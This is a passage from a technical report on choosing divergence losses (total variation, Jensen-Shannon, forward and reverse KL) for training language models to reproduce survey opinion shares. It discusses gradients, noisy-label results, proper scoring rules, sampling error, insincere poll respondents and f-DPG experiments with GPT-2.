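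TV's gradient stays the same size but changes sign when the share passes the target, so with a constant learning rate the model keeps overshooting in alternating directions. On an evenly split two-option question, each step moves the share by about one eighth of the learning rate, no matter how small the remaining error is. The model settles only if the learning rate falls.

The constant size of the TV gradient also explains why the third question had no effect on the best prediction under TV in the earlier example of one prediction for three questions. Each question's gradient has the same size, so the two questions that agree outweigh the one that differs. Under forward KL, the question with the larger error has the larger gradient, which moves the best prediction to the mean.

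*Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in real training, where a small draft model has to match a large model's probabilities over a whole vocabulary. Late in training, many tokens have only tiny errors, so small changes in the text or the weights flip the signs of many gradients at once. The paper calls this "late-stage dense-gradient jitter". Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced part of the TV gradient with a correction to tokens the draft model had sampled, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. At the last three checkpoints of one training run, the variance of the full gradient was 0.16 to 0.17 with this correction and 0.39 to 0.42 without it. They offer jitter as a possible explanation, but the comparison does not separate it from other sources of variance. A survey question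 has far fewer options than a vocabulary has tokens, but a training batch could have the same problem if the predictions for many questions are nearly correct.

Taking the square root of the JSD creates a similar kink. The JS distance's gradient is the JSD's gradient divided by twice the distance. Close to a match, both shrink in proportion to the error, so their ratio stays roughly constant. With two options, the JS distance's gradient there is about √(p(1 − p)/8) in size, compared with p(1 − p) for TV. For an answer that 2% of people give, the JS distance's gradient is about 0.05 and TV's is about 0.02, so the JS distance gives a stronger training signal on rare answers. At an exact match the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and training software can return an invalid number unless the programmer adds a small constant under the root.

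The division also changes the relative weight of questions. A question with a JS distance of 0.02 has its JSD gradient multiplied by 25, while one with a distance of 0.5 keeps its gradient unchanged. Training on the JS distance therefore gives more weight to questions the model gets nearly right, at the expense of those it gets badly wrong. The plain JSD does not have this problem and is easier to use as a loss.

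### Evidence from classification with wrong labels

The longest experimental record for TV as a training loss comes from image and text classification, using datasets where each example has one label and some labels are wrong. The target gives probability 1 to the label and 0 to every other class, so the sum of absolute differences between target and prediction is 2 − 2q_y, where q_y is the model's probability for the label. Researchers call this loss mean absolute error (MAE). It is twice TV, though some papers drop the factor of two.

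Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that MAE tolerates random labeling errors. With k classes, its values for all possible labels add up to 2k − 2, whatever the model predicts. Suppose each label has a probability η of being replaced by a different one chosen at random. The expected loss on the noisy labels is then a constant plus (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) times the expected loss on the clean ones. As long as that factor is positive, the same model minimises both. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the factor is one third. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its sum over the labels depends on the prediction.

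They then trained networks on two image datasets and four text datasets with some of the training labels corrupted, and tested them on clean labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, corrupting 60% of the labels lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with MAE. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy and from 78.1% to 53.3% with MAE. They also warned that training with MAE is slow because its gradient can quickly saturate.

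Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, showed how serious this can be. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With only correct labels, the best accuracy with MAE in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. When they corrupted 40% of the labels, accuracy was 9.0% with MAE and 48.2% with cross-entropy. Ghosh and colleagues' proof concerns which model has the lowest loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

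The logit gradients account for much of this. An untrained model with 100 classes gives the correct one a probability of about 0.01. The gradient on that class's logit is −0.99 under cross-entropy and −0.0099 under TV, a hundredfold difference. With ten classes the difference is only tenfold, which fits the milder slowdown on CIFAR-10.

As a compromise, Zhang and Sabuncu proposed the loss (1 − q_y^r)/r, which approaches cross-entropy as r goes to zero and equals TV at r = 1. With r = 0.7 and 40% of labels wrong, it reached 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, better than cross-entropy or TV.

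Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, similarly modified the JSD by giving unequal weights to the label and the prediction. After rescaling, their loss approaches cross-entropy as the label's weight goes to zero and TV as it goes to one. They trained every loss in the same setup, with five runs each. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels replaced at random, accuracy was 55.8% for cross-entropy and 71.1% for the weighted JSD. A generalised version, which also rewards consistent predictions across altered copies of an image, reached 75.7%. When they instead replaced 40% of labels with a related class, the weighted JSD scored 49.4%, about the same as cross-entropy, but the generalised version still helped, reaching 63.7%.

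The label's weight controlled the trade-off much as expected from the limits. With 40% random noise, validation accuracy was 70.0% at a weight of 0.1, 71.5% at 0.5 and 55.3% at 0.9. The model learned slowly at the highest weight, where the loss is closest to TV. At 60% noise, the model with the lowest weight learned quickly but later fitted the wrong labels.

These results are old, but later work has confirmed the basic problem. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) ran new baselines in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. On clean CIFAR-100, MAE reached 16.7% accuracy and cross-entropy 77.3%. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels wrong, MAE did better, with 77.3% against 51.9%. Their solution, α-MAE, combines MAE with a loss whose gradient never fades because it is linear in the logits. On CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 74.0% with clean labels and 56.4% with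 60% noise, compared with 3.8% for MAE at that noise level.

That solution does not carry over directly to opinion matching, because a linear loss has no minimum at the human shares. The model can keep lowering the loss by making its logits more extreme. This is acceptable in image classification, where only the top class matters, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues normalise the logits to keep them from growing too large.

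A deeper problem with using this literature to recommend TV for opinions is that the formulas do not distinguish a wrong label from a minority opinion. Both are answers in the data to which the model gives a low probability. MAE is robust to wrong labels because such answers have little effect on training. That is useful for labeling photographs of cats and dogs, but in a survey the disagreement is part of what the model should learn. If the model were trained with MAE on single respondents' answers instead of the share of people giving each answer, it would even learn to give only the most popular answer.

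### Restoring the gradient on lost answers

The simplest remedy is to train with forward KL first and switch to a bounded measure once every answer has a reasonable share. The best evidence for this order comes from speculative decoding, where a lower TV directly means more accepted tokens. Samarin and colleagues trained draft models from random initial weights for use with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model. On coding problems, with both models sampling at random, the system averaged 4.31 tokens per round after training with forward KL and 3.25 after training with TV.

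They explain this with a simplified case. A new draft model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, while the large model concentrates on k of them. The size of the gradient is then about 1/√k under forward KL and √k/V under TV. With V = 100,000 and k = 10, forward KL's gradient is 10,000 times larger. A softmax over five answer letters avoids such a small TV gradient at the start of training, since each letter begins with a probability of around 0.2. The problem remains for a loss over the whole vocabulary if the model initially gives the answer letters very little probability.

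In contrast, Zhou and colleagues started from pretrained draft models, for which TV was at least competitive with the other losses. Zhang and colleagues likewise fine-tuned their draft model on text from the large model before switching to a TV-based loss. *Draft, Verify, and Improve* (2025) compared training on KL alone with training only on a reward for accepted tokens. Acceptance rose steadily to around 80% with KL, but stayed flat and noisy with the reward, which was too sparse to learn from.

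Most language models used for opinion matching have already had KL-based pretraining. Some survey answers may still start with too little probability to give a useful gradient, because later training may have suppressed them. The initial KL phase therefore has to train on the survey shares themselves. This phase affects only the path of training, so if the model cannot fit every question, a long final phase with TV will still move it towards the compromise that minimises TV, which may leave out some minority answers.

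**Mixing losses** keeps some of forward KL's gradient throughout. Under the mixture λ KL + (1 − λ) TV, a lost answer gets at least λ times the gradient it would get from forward KL alone. With equal weights, the gradient on the lost 10% view is −0.05, half of forward KL's and fifty times TV's. Classification researchers have long used such mixtures. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) notes that symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted average of cross-entropy and MAE. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random noise, Englesson and Azizpour measured 68.2% accuracy for symmetric cross-entropy and 55.8% for cross-entropy, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 48.4% and 47.8%. The benefit probably depends on the weights and other training settings.

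Samarin and colleagues change the mixture during training. They set λ = exp(−3(1 − TV)), using the average TV, so forward KL dominates when the match is poor and TV dominates as it improves. On the coding problems this gave 4.52 tokens per round, compared with 4.36 for a fixed equal mixture and 4.31 for forward KL. The schedule works well for speculative decoding, but it could cause trouble in opinion matching because it reduces the weight on KL when the overall match is good, even if one answer is almost missing. A model that has nearly lost a view held by 10% of people can still have a TV of only 0.099. If that is the average TV, λ is 0.067 and the gradient on the lost view is −0.0076, thirteen times weaker than under forward KL.

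Their other loss, −ln(1 − TV), has the same limitation. Its gradient is the TV gradient divided by 1 − TV, which makes it much larger when the two distributions barely overlap. For the lost view, the increase is only 11%.

**Skewing the JSD** towards forward KL is a third option, and it keeps the loss bounded. Let w be the weight on the human distribution and m_w = wp + (1 − w)q the weighted midpoint. Englesson and Azizpour's loss is

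[w KL(p||m_w) + (1 − w) KL(q||m_w)] / [−(1 − w) ln(1 − w)]

The same derivation as before gives its logit gradient:

q_i (ln(q_i/m_w,i) − KL(q||m_w)) / (−ln(1 − w))

As w goes to zero, this approaches q_i − p_i, the gradient of forward KL. The limit holds for survey shares as well as single labels. In the two cases from before, the gradients are:

| Weight on the human distribution | Lost view | Excess |
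|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.002 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 (ordinary JSD, rescaled) | −0.006 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | −0.023 | 0.079 |
| 0.01 | −0.068 | 0.080 |
| Limit at 0 (forward KL) | −0.099 | 0.080 |

The skew makes the gradient on the lost view more than ten times larger and hardly changes the gradient on the excess. The loss behaves much like forward KL on the lost view only when the weight is about as small as the ratio q_i/p_i. Here the model gives that view one hundredth as often as people do, and a weight of 0.01 gives about 69% of forward KL's gradient. The loss still has a maximum, which rises from 2 at equal weights to 3.4 at a weight of 0.1 and 5.6 at 0.01.

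At the other end, as w approaches 1, Englesson and Azizpour's rescaled loss approaches TV, but this requires a target that gives zero to every class but one. If every answer has a positive human share, the loss goes to zero instead. Dividing the weighted JSD by 1 − w alone gives reverse KL in the limit. So for most opinion questions, changing the weight moves the JSD between the two directions of KL, and no setting turns it into TV.

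## Survey data: shares, single answers and sampling error

The gradients above apply when the target is a list of shares, but a raw survey file has one row per respondent. A developer can add up the rows into shares before training, or train on one answer at a time, as ordinary language-model training does with text. Both methods have the same optimal model under cross-entropy, but under TV or the JSD, training on single answers produces a model that exaggerates the majority answer and loses the minority answers.

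### Training on one answer at a time

A single answer y can be treated as a target distribution with probability 1 on y and 0 on every other option. The cross-entropy loss on it is −ln q_y, and the average loss over respondents is −Σ p_i ln q_i. This average differs from forward KL only by a constant, so it is lowest when q = p. One person's answer is a very noisy estimate of the population's shares, but the noise averages out under cross-entropy.

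The TV between a single answer and the model is 1 − q_y, so the expected loss is

1 − Σ p_i q_i

The expected loss is linear in the model's shares, and it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common answer. In the neighbour poll, where the human shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model that matches these shares exactly has an expected loss of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for a model that always gives the most common answer.

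The JSD has a milder form of the same fault. The midpoint between the single answer and the model gives (1 + q_y)/2 to y and q_j/2 to every other option j. Substituting these into the definition gives

JSD = ln 2 − ½[(1 + q_y) ln(1 + q_y) − q_y ln q_y]

The slope of this loss with respect to q_y is −½ ln(1 + 1/q_y). Suppose a question has two options with true shares p and 1 − p. The expected loss is lowest where the slopes from the two kinds of respondent cancel:

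p ln(1 + 1/q) = (1 − p) ln(1 + 1/(1 − q))

For p = 0.7 the solution is q ≈ 0.82, so the model learns a 70/30 split as about 82/18. For a small minority of size e, the logarithm on the majority's side is close to ln 2, and the share the model gives the minority is about 2^(−(1 − e)/e), which falls extremely fast as e shrinks.

| True minority share | Learned with cross-entropy | Learned with JSD | Learned with TV |
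|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 34% | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2% | 2% | about 2 in 10¹⁵ | 0 |

The JS distance does worse than the JSD on single answers. If more than half of people give the same answer, the triangle inequality implies that the best prediction puts all its probability on that answer, as with the three questions earlier. Reverse KL can't be used here because a single answer gives every other option zero probability, so the loss is infinite for any prediction that gives one of those options some probability.

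Skewing the JSD towards forward KL, as Englesson and Azizpour do, makes the model underestimate small shares less. With a weight of 0.1 on the human answer, the model learns a 10% minority as 6.4% but a 2% tail as only 0.06%. At a weight of 0.01, it learns the 2% tail as 1.6%.

TV is still an unreliable objective when each observed share comes from only a handful of answers. On a two-option question, TV is the absolute difference between the observed share and the model's. The median of the observed values minimizes absolute error, as *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) notes, while the mean minimizes squared error. If 2% of people give a harmful answer and the shares come from groups of fewer than 35 respondents, more than half of the groups will contain nobody who gives it. The median share is then zero, so a model trained with TV learns to predict zero.

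Single answers can distort a score as well as a loss. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used a version of the JSD to measure how much answers change between related or reworded questions. They had probabilities for most of the models' answers, but only the chosen option for human participants, which they coded as 0 or 1. A model that leans 60/40 every time therefore looks perfectly consistent, while a person with the same leaning who picks afresh each time would give different answers to 48% of pairs of questions. They found that large models were at least as consistent as their participants, and the coding may explain part of that.

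### Which losses work on single answers

A loss is proper if its expected value over individual answers is lowest when the model reports the true shares, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They also give the theorem that a loss on single answers has its lowest expected value at the true conditional shares, whatever the questions and populations, if and only if it is proper.

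The TV loss fails this test. Its equivalent as a reward is the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that this score is intuitively appealing but not proper, because it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely outcomes.

No loss computed on single answers has TV or the JSD as its expected value, even up to a term that does not involve the model. The expected value of any loss S(q, y) is Σ p_i S(q, i), which is linear in the human shares p, so a divergence must also be linear in p apart from such a term. Forward KL meets this condition because it equals Σ p_i ln p_i − Σ p_i ln q_i, and the first sum does not affect training. TV does not, because |p_i − q_i| has a kink where p_i equals q_i, and the kink moves with the model's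 shares q. The JSD also fails because it contains the entropy of the midpoint of p and q, which cannot be split into a part linear in p and a part that does not involve q.

Divergences of the required form are called Bregman divergences. Each one is the gap at p between a convex function and its tangent at q. *Information Measures* (2014) proves that, for two or more options, KL is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, up to a constant factor. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) cites this result as well known. So forward KL is the only f-divergence that can train a model on single answers without distortion.

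A loss can be both bounded and strictly proper. One example is the Brier score, Σ (δ_iy − q_i)², where δ_iy is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 otherwise, which never exceeds 2. Its divergence is the squared distance Σ (p_i − q_i)², which is also symmetric. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result of Savage's that, on a two-option question, any symmetric divergence from a proper loss must be a multiple of (p − q)². But the Brier score, like TV, has a small gradient on answers the model has almost stopped giving. If 10% of people hold a view on a two-option question and the model gives it only 0.1% of the time, the gradient on that view's logit is −0.0004, less than half the size of TV's.

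To use TV or the JSD, the developer has to count the answers first and then compare the model with the resulting shares. This is easy for a poll with fixed options and a thousand respondents, but impossible for free-text answers that are all worded differently or for questions that only one person answered. In those cases, cross-entropy is the natural choice.

### How few people stand behind a rare answer

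Survey shares are estimates. If 1% of a population gives some answer, a subgroup of 300 respondents will contain three such people on average. The number will be between zero and six in about 97% of samples, so the published share could be anywhere from 0% to 2%. In about 5% of samples, nobody gives the answer at all. If three of the 300 respondents give it, the 95% confidence interval for the population share runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. One respondent who ticks the wrong box changes the published share by a third of a percentage point.

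Survey weights can make this worse, because an estimate that depends heavily on a few respondents carries less information than one that weights the same number of respondents equally. Wu and Bodhwani advise reporting the number of respondents in each subgroup and carrying the uncertainty in the human shares through to the final score. They also warn that splitting the population further, for example from age to age by religion, leaves fewer people in each cell.

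Sampling error does more than blur a TV score. It pushes the score up. A model can match the population exactly and still differ from the sample, and every difference counts as positive. If the model is perfect and the sample has n respondents, the expected TV is roughly

Σ √(p_i(1 − p_i)/(2πn))

while the expected JSD is roughly (K − 1)/(8n) in natural logarithms, where K is the number of options. The table shows what a perfect model would score on average in the neighbour poll:

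| Respondents | TV | JSD (base 2) | JS distance (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0036 | 0.053 |
| 300 | 0.029 | 0.0012 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.017 |

As noted earlier, 0.0012 is the highest JSD that guarantees a 1% tail will at most double. With 300 respondents, sampling noise alone would give a perfect model about that score, so a survey of this size could not confirm that a model meets the limit.

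Sociologists found the same bias when measuring segregation. Their dissimilarity index is the TV between two groups' distributions over neighbourhoods, schools or firms. Mazza and Punzo (2015), in *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections*, proved that the index's bias is never negative. D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021), in *segregsmall*, describe how such indices indicate segregation where none exists when each unit has few people.

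In opinion matching, the bias makes small groups look badly represented. A model that fits everyone equally well would have an average TV of 0.050 on a subgroup of 100 and 0.016 on a national sample of 1,000. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for unfairness towards the smaller group. The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because noise in both directions cancels out once the gap is clearly larger than the noise. For the model with shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose true TV is 0.10, a sample of 300 gives about 0.11 on average.

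The error shrinks slowly as the number of respondents grows. According to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020), a sample proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate shares over d options to within a TV of ε. With five equally popular options, about 6,400 respondents are needed to bring the average error down to 0.01.

Sampling the model's answers also adds noise, which can give the wrong model the best score. Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, analysed the squared distance between a known target and the shares in n sampled answers. On average, this equals the true squared distance plus the variance of the sampled shares, and a model can reduce that variance by giving rare answers less often. If 10% of people hold a view, the best-scoring model gives that view 5.6% of the time when the evaluator draws ten answers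 per question, and never gives it when the evaluator draws five.

Subtracting an estimate of the variance removes the bias exactly for squared distance. Frongillo and colleagues prove that a fixed number of answers allows an exact correction only if the divergence is a polynomial in the sampled shares. TV and the JSD are not polynomials, so their corrections can only be approximate. Reading q directly from the model's probabilities for the answer letters avoids error from sampling the model's answers, but the human shares remain noisy.

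### Zero counts and smoothing

In small samples, a count of zero can make KL infinite. This happens to reverse KL when nobody in the sample chose an option, and to forward KL when an option that people chose is missing from the model's sampled answers. A human count of zero doesn't make forward KL infinite, because that option contributes 0 to the sum, but training then lowers the model's probability for an answer that may have real support in the population.

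The usual remedy is to add a constant γ to every count before computing the shares:

smoothed share = (n_i + γ)/(n + Kγ)

where n_i is the number of people who chose option i. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) describes the two common choices, γ = 1 (the Laplace estimator) and γ = ½ (the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator). The theory supports smoothing for KL. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) cites a proof that the expected KL error of the Laplace estimator is within a factor of two of the best achievable rate. Under TV, the raw shares already achieve the best rate, so TV needs no smoothing. The JSD stays finite without it too.

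Smoothing pulls every distribution towards an even split, which raises the shares of rare answers. On a question with five options and 300 respondents, an option that nobody chose gets a share of 0.33% with γ = 1 and 0.17% with γ = ½. With 20 respondents, it gets 4.0% or 2.2%. If that option expresses open prejudice, the developer has added a prejudice to the target that no respondent expressed.

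The constant γ also affects the penalty. Suppose the model gives 2% of its answers to the option that nobody chose in the sample of 300. That option adds 0.036 to reverse KL with γ = 1, 0.050 with γ = ½ and 0.128 with γ = 0.01. Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling, which uses data from larger groups to stabilise a small group's estimates. Shrinking a subgroup's shares towards the national shares is usually more sensible than shrinking them towards an even split, though it can hide a real difference between the subgroup and the nation.

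### Careless and joking respondents

Larger samples reduce sampling error but not the error from people who answer falsely. Suppose a fraction c of respondents click at random, rush through for a reward or answer as a joke, and their answers have the distribution r. If the sincere shares are p, the survey measures (1 − c)p + cr. The TV between the measured and sincere shares is c × TV(r, p), which is at most c. The JSD in base 2 is also at most c.

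Forward KL from the measured shares has no upper limit, unlike TV and JSD. In an online survey experiment in February 2022, 12% of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. If a model claims to have the licence one time in 100,000, its TV from the measured shares is 0.12 and its JSD is below 0.12 in base 2, but its forward KL is about 1.01 nats. As a score, forward KL severely penalises this realistic model for not reproducing false survey answers.

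The submarine question comes from Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). Opt-in polls recruit people through banner ads and similar sources instead of selecting them at random. Pew had found that insincere respondents in these polls inflate estimates of rare attitudes, especially among those who say they are young or Hispanic. Among people who identified as Hispanic, 24% claimed to have a submarine licence, compared with 2% of others.

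A poll published by The Economist and the polling company YouGov in December 2023 drew attention to the problem when it reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the result almost certainly wrong. In January 2024, Pew repeated five of the poll's questions, with the same wording, in a survey of 5,140 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Pew found that 3% of adults under 30 agreed with the statement, the same as in every other age group.

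| Adults under 30 | Opt-in poll | Probability-based survey |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that the Holocaust is a myth | 20% | 3% |
| Say abortion should be always illegal or legal only in special circumstances | 48% | 23% |

Sampling error can hardly explain the first row, because the standard error of a 3% share is about one percentage point even in a subgroup of 300. Pew's explanation is that many insincere respondents claimed to be under 30, and the abortion figures fit this. According to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, Pew's abortion result agrees with many other polls. If the 3% is right and the sincere respondents were typical, at least 17.5% of the young people in the opt-in sample must have answered falsely, and more if some of the insincere ones disagreed with the statement.

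The 3% is uncertain too. Pew would not have chosen this wording, because some people agree with any statement they find confusing, "is a myth" is ambiguous, and a topic this sensitive can provoke answers that do not reflect real beliefs. But both sides of the comparison used the same wording, so wording alone cannot explain the gap. About 17 of the 20 points in this harmful tail were probably measurement error.

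A bounded loss would not have removed the false answers. TV, the JSD and KL all have the same optimum, so under any of them, a model trained on the opt-in shares with enough freedom to fit every question would learn to deny the Holocaust in one answer out of five. Its TV from the opt-in target would be zero, but from Pew's target its TV would be at least 0.17 and its JSD at least 0.057 in base 2. The bound of c limits how far false answers can move the target, but it can't be used to identify which answers are false.

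TV discards false answers when they affect a minority of the questions that a model cannot tell apart, or when the model trains on single answers, but in these cases it also discards sincere minority answers. JSD shows the same problem if each row of the table is treated as a two-option question and the model trains on one respondent at a time. The model would learn the inflated 20% as 5.9%, fairly close to Pew's 3%, but it would also learn the 23% with restrictive views on abortion, an ordinary political minority, as 9%. If the data had been sound and had shown 3% agreeing with the statement about the Holocaust, the model would have learned to agree about once in five billion answers. Robustness to bogus answers and neglect of real minorities both come from giving little weight to answers that few people give.

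Telling the two apart requires information beyond the shares. Questions with impossible answers, such as the one about submarines, give a lower limit on the fraction of false respondents in a sample, and a developer can drop people who fail them before computing any target. Probability-based samples avoid much of the problem but cost more. The choice matters most for targets specific to one group, because insincere respondents are concentrated in the groups they falsely claim to belong to. Without screening or a probability-based sample, a model trained to answer as young or Hispanic Americans do could learn to attribute opinions to these groups that came largely from people outside them.

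## Training on sampled text with each divergence

When a survey question has fixed options, a developer can compute the model's shares from a few logits. If the model answers in its own words, an opinion's share is the total probability of every text that expresses it, and there are too many such texts to add up. The developer has to sample texts, sort them by opinion and train on the counts. Of the measures here, only forward KL can avoid sampling, because the model can be trained directly on texts that people have written. That isn't possible when a poll supplies only shares.

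### From a divergence to a reward

Policy gradient is the standard method for training a model on its own samples. The model generates a text y, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and training raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to that reward. Over many samples, the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

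A divergence is not an average of fixed rewards, because the value of one more text with a given opinion depends on how often the model already gives that opinion. Go and colleagues proved that policy gradient still works if the reward is chosen correctly. If f is written as a function of the model's probability divided by the target's, then

∇D = E[f′(q(y)/p(y)) ∇ ln q(y)], with y sampled from the model

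Each text therefore gets the reward −f′(q(y)/p(y)). This is called a pseudo-reward because, unlike an ordinary reward, it changes as the model changes. The training method is named f-DPG after distributional policy gradient, an earlier method for forward KL.

The table gives each pseudo-reward as a function of u = p(y)/q(y), the target probability divided by the model's. Each is shifted by a constant so that it is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The Jensen-Shannon row is half the source paper's version because that paper defines the divergence as twice the usual one. The last two columns use the earlier examples of a view that 10% of people hold and the model gives 0.1% of the time (u = 100), and a harmful answer that 2% of people give and the model gives 10% of the time (u = 0.2).

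| Measure | Pseudo-reward | Lower limit | Upper limit | Lost view | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | −1 | none | 99 | −0.8 |
| Reverse KL | ln u | none | none | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| TV | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | −½ | ½ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| JSD | ½ ln((1 + u)/2) | −0.35 | none | 2.0 | −0.26 |

Only TV's pseudo-reward is bounded both above and below. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the JSD's pseudo-reward has no upper limit, even though the JSD itself never exceeds ln 2. The pseudo-reward grows slowly, however, and reaches 5 only when the target probability is about 44,000 times the model's.

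A large reward has no effect until the model writes a text that earns it. If the model expresses the lost view in one of every thousand texts, 94% of batches of 64 don't contain it. Under forward KL, the correction depends on an occasional reward of 99, which makes training noisy. Under TV, the same text earns only 0.5.

### Experiments with GPT-2

f-DPG requires a target distribution that gives every possible text a probability, at least up to a constant factor. Go and colleagues built such targets by reweighting a pretrained model. To set the shares of texts with particular features, they multiplied the model's probability for each text by an exponential function of the text's features. If the features are opinion labels, this multiplies the probability of every text with opinion k by p_k/a_k, where p_k is the target share for that opinion and a_k is the original model's share. The resulting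 distribution has the target shares and keeps the original distribution of wording within each opinion.

They trained models with forward KL, reverse KL, TV and JSD, and scored each model on all four divergences. Most experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

**Sentiment.** The target favoured texts that a classifier rated as positive. Training with reverse KL gave by far the best reverse KL score and the most positive texts, but it did badly on the other three divergences and produced less varied text. The other three objectives reduced all four divergences, and JSD did best overall.

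In the required-word task, every text had to contain a particular word. The original model used "amazing" in about one text in a thousand and "Wikileaks" in about eight in a million. Training on forward KL gave worse results than training on any other usable objective, even when the results were scored by forward KL. Reverse KL could not be used with the strict version of the target, because that version gives zero probability to any text without the word.

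In the gender balance experiment, the model was supposed to mention science in every biography it wrote and use more female than male pronouns in half of them. Reverse KL matched these requirements best, though apparently with some loss of diversity. Forward KL again matched them worst.

In the religious regard experiment, a classifier scored how favourably texts described a religious group. Texts about Muslims started at 0.385, and the target was 0.568, the score for texts about Christians. Training raised the ratio between the two groups' scores from 0.68 to 0.80 on average. TV did poorly because the model began close to the target, where TV's pseudo-reward jumps between ½ and −½, and the resulting noise kept training from converging well.

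Go and colleagues attribute forward KL's poor results to its highly variable pseudo-rewards. That is probably only part of the explanation, because forward KL still lagged when larger batches reduced the variance. It also lagged when the target was a model with the same architecture as the one being trained, so a target the model cannot match does not explain the poor results. On the sentiment task, the ranking of the objectives stayed roughly the same as model size increased to 1.5 billion parameters.

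These experiments are useful evidence about noise in training, but weak evidence about which divergence to choose for matching opinion distributions. The models were small and had no instruction tuning, and instruction tuning often makes a model's answers less varied. The gender target is the closest to an opinion distribution, but it specified only one share, not one for each of several answers. The required-word tasks show that a large pseudo-reward for rare texts does not guarantee good training on them.

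*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also addresses the loss of diversity under reverse KL. It argues that ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers minimises reverse KL and concentrates on a few solutions. The paper applies f-DPG to reasoning models, with a target that keeps only the original model's correct solutions. It uses alpha-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL, to trade precision against diversity.

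### Whole texts, tokens and opinions

Part of the noise in f-DPG comes from comparing the probabilities of whole texts. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the target and the model compound. If the target gives each of 200 tokens 2% more probability than the model does, it gives the whole text about 52 times as much probability. Forward KL uses this ratio as its pseudo-reward.

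For KL, the comparison can be made token by token. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over texts gives

KL(P||Q) = Σ_t E[KL(p_t||q_t)], with the preceding tokens drawn from P

where P and Q are distributions over whole texts, and p_t and q_t are the next-token distributions after the same preceding tokens. With human texts as P, this is why ordinary next-token training minimises forward KL over whole texts.

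The JSD does not split this way, because it compares each distribution with their midpoint. The midpoint of two distributions over texts mixes them equally at the start, but the first few words already give some evidence about who is writing. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, derive the exact decomposition. After the preceding tokens h, the even mixture becomes a weighted one, with weight

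α(h) = P(h)/(P(h) + Q(h))

on the human distribution, and the JSD of the texts is the sum of the expected skewed JSDs,

α KL(p_t||m) + (1 − α) KL(q_t||m), where m = αp_t + (1 − α)q_t

with h drawn from the even mixture of P and Q. The skew resembles Englesson and Azizpour's weighted loss, but here the weight changes with every preceding word.

Suppose every answer has two words. People open with "Honestly" 90% of the time and "Well" 10% of the time, and the model does the reverse. People then always write "yes", and the model always writes "no". The two never produce the same text, so the JSD between their texts is at its maximum, 0.693 in natural logarithms. The first word contributes 0.368. Adding an ordinary JSD of 0.693 for the second word would give 1.061, which exceeds the maximum. The skewed JSD instead weights people and the model in proportion to how often each writes the first word.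 The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 after "Honestly" and 0.1 and 0.9 after "Well". The skewed JSD is 0.325 in both cases, which brings the total to 0.693.

A developer who averages ordinary JSDs over tokens is therefore not minimising the JSD of the texts. The average can still be a reasonable loss, since it is zero when every next-token distribution matches. The exact version requires the probability of each opening under the human distribution, which is usually unknown. TV has no exact token-level sum, but the sum of the expected token-level TVs is an upper bound on the TV of the texts.

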